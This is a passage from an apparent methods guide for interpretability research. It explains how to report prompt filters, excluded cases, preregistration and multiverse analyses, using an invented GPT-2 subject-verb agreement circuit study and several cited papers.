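| Rule 1 | Both nouns are single tokens. Set on 3 March, before any model run, because the method compares prompts token by token |
| Rule 2 | The model prefers the right verb form. Set on 3 March, before any model run, because the study concerns how the model succeeds |
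| Rule 3 | The model prefers it by at least 1 logit. Set on 19 March, after the first circuits, because they varied between samples |
| Counts | 2,400 candidates; 2,160 after rule 1; 1,620 after rule 2; 1,215 after rule 3, all analysed |
| Excluded cases | Mostly sentences with one singular and one plural noun |
| Results with and without the filter | The circuit chooses the same verb form as the model on 94% of new prompts that pass every rule, 72% of those that fail only rule 3 and 40% of those that fail rule 2. A circuit found without rules 2 and 3 has a Jaccard index of 0.52 with the reported one |
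| Seeds | Prompt seeds 1 to 5, all reported (counts are for seed 1); no random step in the method; one trained model |
| Settings tried | Three circuit sizes and two kinds of contrast prompt; results for all six combinations in the appendix |

The counts are more useful when researchers break them down by a feature that might matter.

| Step | All prompts | Nouns with the same number | Nouns with different numbers |
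|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| After rule 1 | 2,160 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| After rule 2 | 1,620 | 1,026 | 594 |
| After rule 3 | 1,215 | 891 | 324 |

In "The keys near the cabinets", both nouns are plural, so a model can choose the right verb form using only the nearest noun. Such sentences make up half of the candidates but 73% of the remaining prompts. The reported circuit could therefore describe this shortcut more than any process that finds the subject. Readers could not have detected this problem from the overall retention rate of 51% alone.

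A study can lose settings as well as prompts. Mahale lost 2,640 of the 18,480 combinations of settings planned for GPT-2 small because one discovery method crashed every time. The threshold rule then removed more than half of the rest, but hardly any that used comprehensiveness as the metric, so comprehensiveness has about twice the weight in the averages that Mahale intended.

Even the rule for breaking ties belongs under "settings tried". *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares the ten highest-scoring attention heads in two versions of a model that predicts proof steps. Many heads had equal scores. Breaking ties by the order in which the software listed the heads gave a Jaccard index of 0.666, while breaking them at random gave 0.028.

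The same study reports results for both successes and near misses, where the model's output was close to the correct step. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163 for successes and 0.142 for near misses. Here, leaving out the near misses would have made little difference, but readers know this only because the study reports both figures.

### Turning an overclaim into a scoped claim

The team in the invented study might be tempted to write:

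> "We have found the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for subject–verb agreement."

Its evidence supports a narrower statement:

> "A 200-edge circuit chooses the same verb form as GPT-2 small 94% of the time on sentences from eight templates where the model prefers the correct form by at least one logit. These sentences are 51% of the candidates. On the excluded prompts, where the model prefers the wrong form or prefers the correct one by less than one logit, the circuit matches the model 54% of the time."

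The second version gives the model, the templates, the rule, the share of prompts that pass and the result on those that don't. It also uses "a circuit" instead of "the circuit". The whole statement belongs in the abstract, since many readers will read nothing else. Later sentences can refer to "eligible prompts" without repeating the details.

Erramilli also lists the scope of each main claim alongside the test that should follow. For the experiments on GPT-2 and Qwen, the scope is specific models, heads and ablations, and a narrow range of prompts. The next test would use more models and new templates.

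### Hard cases

#### A rule changed after the results

The team in the invented example added rule 3 after seeing its first circuits. The rule may be sensible, but the team might not have added it if those circuits had looked better. The team should report the results with and without rule 3, then apply the rule, unchanged, to fresh prompts.

Researchers disagree about how much a deviation from the plan should count against a study. The plan for *What Does a Harness Repair?* made every claim "descriptive only" after any recorded deviation, and the paper follows that rule. The rule is simple to enforce, but it treats a harmless correction the same as a change that rescued the main result. Mahale instead keeps a dated log that shows whether each deviation came before or after the affected result. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also gives the timing of its deviations. For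 example, the researchers discarded a first set of text samples before scoring because a sampling artefact had distorted where the peak activations fell. Timing is the better guide because a change made before the results exist cannot have been chosen to fit them.

#### An exploratory finding

Suppose the team notices that one head seems to track plural subjects. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains that testing this idea on the same data would be circular, because the data that suggested the hypothesis will naturally support it. The team can still publish the observation if they call it exploratory, say how many heads they examined and, if possible, test the head on new prompts.

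Erramilli did this in another GPT-2 experiment, which compared methods for choosing heads to disable so that the model's preference for the right name fell by a target amount. A pilot had suggested a target of 1 logit. On new prompts, the best method's error was 10.9% lower than the error from leaving the model alone. Erramilli disclosed that the pilot had influenced the choice of target and later reported results for the other targets. Readers could not have guessed from the 1-logit result that the same method did 46.2% worse than leaving the model alone at 0.5 logits.

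A plan can also prevent an exploratory result from replacing a failed main test. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of interventions inside models that use tools, states that secondary results may not "rescue a failed primary".

#### Excluded cases that nobody can measure

Some cases produce no score, either because a program crashes or because the researchers find no satisfying explanation, as happened with about three quarters of the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can still report how many cases failed, why, and what the inputs were like. Mahale checked that every run of one discovery method crashed and no others did, so the crashes did not depend on the other settings.

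They can also calculate bounds, as they can for prompts that a filter removed. In the invented study, the circuit agrees with the model on about 76% of the 2,160 prompts that pass rule 1. The method cannot handle the other 240 candidates, so agreement over all 2,400 lies between 69% and 79%.

It is best to decide in advance how to handle failures. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) includes a template in which researchers define what counts as an invalid output and state what they will do about it, such as rerunning the case once with identical settings before dropping it.

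#### Prompts that nobody can release

Researchers may need to withhold prompts that contain private information or dangerous instructions, or that would spoil a test if published. The records for *When Does Correction Become Repair?* contain a permanent identifier, the scores and the predictions for each case, but not the prompt. Readers can use these records to recalculate averages and retention rates, but they can't judge whether the prompts represent the task. Publishing the templates, the features of each prompt or harmless examples would help, as would letting an independent researcher inspect the originals.

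Publishing a hash of hidden data lets others check later that nobody has replaced it. Erramilli uses a hash to link each public safety task to its hidden answers. But hashing short prompts one by one is risky, because an outsider can hash likely sentences and look for a match. Adding a secret random string to each prompt before hashing prevents this.

### What preregistration adds

Preregistration and many-settings analysis address a problem that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn described in psychology in 2011. If researchers can choose how to collect and analyse data without disclosing their choices, they can present almost anything as statistically significant. Interpretability researchers have the same freedom when they set eligibility rules.

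*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* reports that Nosek and colleagues argued for preregistration because standard statistical tools "assume prediction". For example, a 95% confidence interval no longer has its stated accuracy if the researcher tried ten filters and reported the one with the clearest result. But the paper itself argues that preregistration isn't necessary for valid inference. An analysis can be sound without being registered, and registering a biased filter does not remove the bias.

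The evidence that preregistration changes results is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors in the preregistered group. Researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preregistration. Still, it suggests that readers should check a paper's preregistered plan instead of trusting the paper because it has one.

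It is hard to verify that researchers registered a plan before seeing the data, because anyone can download a language model and try the prompts privately first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will test it exists. That could work for a claim about many models, but not for one about GPT-2 small, which already exists. For GPT-2 small, researchers could generate the test prompts after registration, using a seed that nobody could have known in advance.

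### Running every defensible analysis

Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis but does not show whether another reasonable one would have given a different answer. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that raw data can become many different data sets, depending on how researchers exclude, transform and code cases. They propose analysing all the reasonable versions and reporting all the results. In practice, the results can differ greatly. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain images. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied.

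The invented team could combine three filters (rule 1 alone, rules 1 and 2, and all three rules) with its two kinds of contrast prompt and three circuit sizes, which gives 18 analyses. If the circuit's behaviour changes only when the filter changes, the team's claim has to mention the filter. A threshold sweep applies the same idea to a single choice.

If 15 of the 18 analyses agree, the claim does not have an 83% chance of being true, because the team chose the settings rather than sampling them at random. Mahale therefore calculates no p-values across settings. Some settings may also test different questions, as different contrast prompts often do, and the team should then report them separately.

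Mahale's results show that such an analysis can identify which choices matter. Fixing the performance metric reduced the share of circuit pairs with different statements from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the prompt variant reduced it only to 72.3%. But the grid contained just two prompt variants for one task, so this is weak evidence that wording rarely matters.

Researchers can manipulate this kind of analysis too, by selectively adding or leaving out settings. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns of this and suggests asking a wider group which settings to include. Registering the list before running the analysis also helps. Mahale did this, but the list covered only the methods available in one software library.

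### Cost and lost exploration

Most of the form takes almost no work to fill in, because the researchers already have the counts and dates. Many-settings analysis takes more computing, but less than it seems to, because researchers can reuse saved edge scores. The invented team needs only two rounds of scoring, one for each kind of contrast prompt, plus the tests of the 18 circuits. Mahale similarly obtained 15,840 combinations from 1,320 discovery runs. For a very large model, researchers may have to test only the two or three choices that seem most likely to matter, and say which they left untested.

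The other objection is that formal rules discourage exploration. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) agree that a young field benefits from a flexible start. They want standards that set only minimum requirements and that researchers can revise. One example is evaluating random or complete slices of the data and reporting negative cases.

Fixing a rule too early can also commit researchers to a bad one. They can avoid this by exploring one set of prompts, choosing their rules there, and registering a plan only for a second set. Researchers doing a purely exploratory study don't need to register a plan. They can use the same form and mark any rules they chose after seeing the results.
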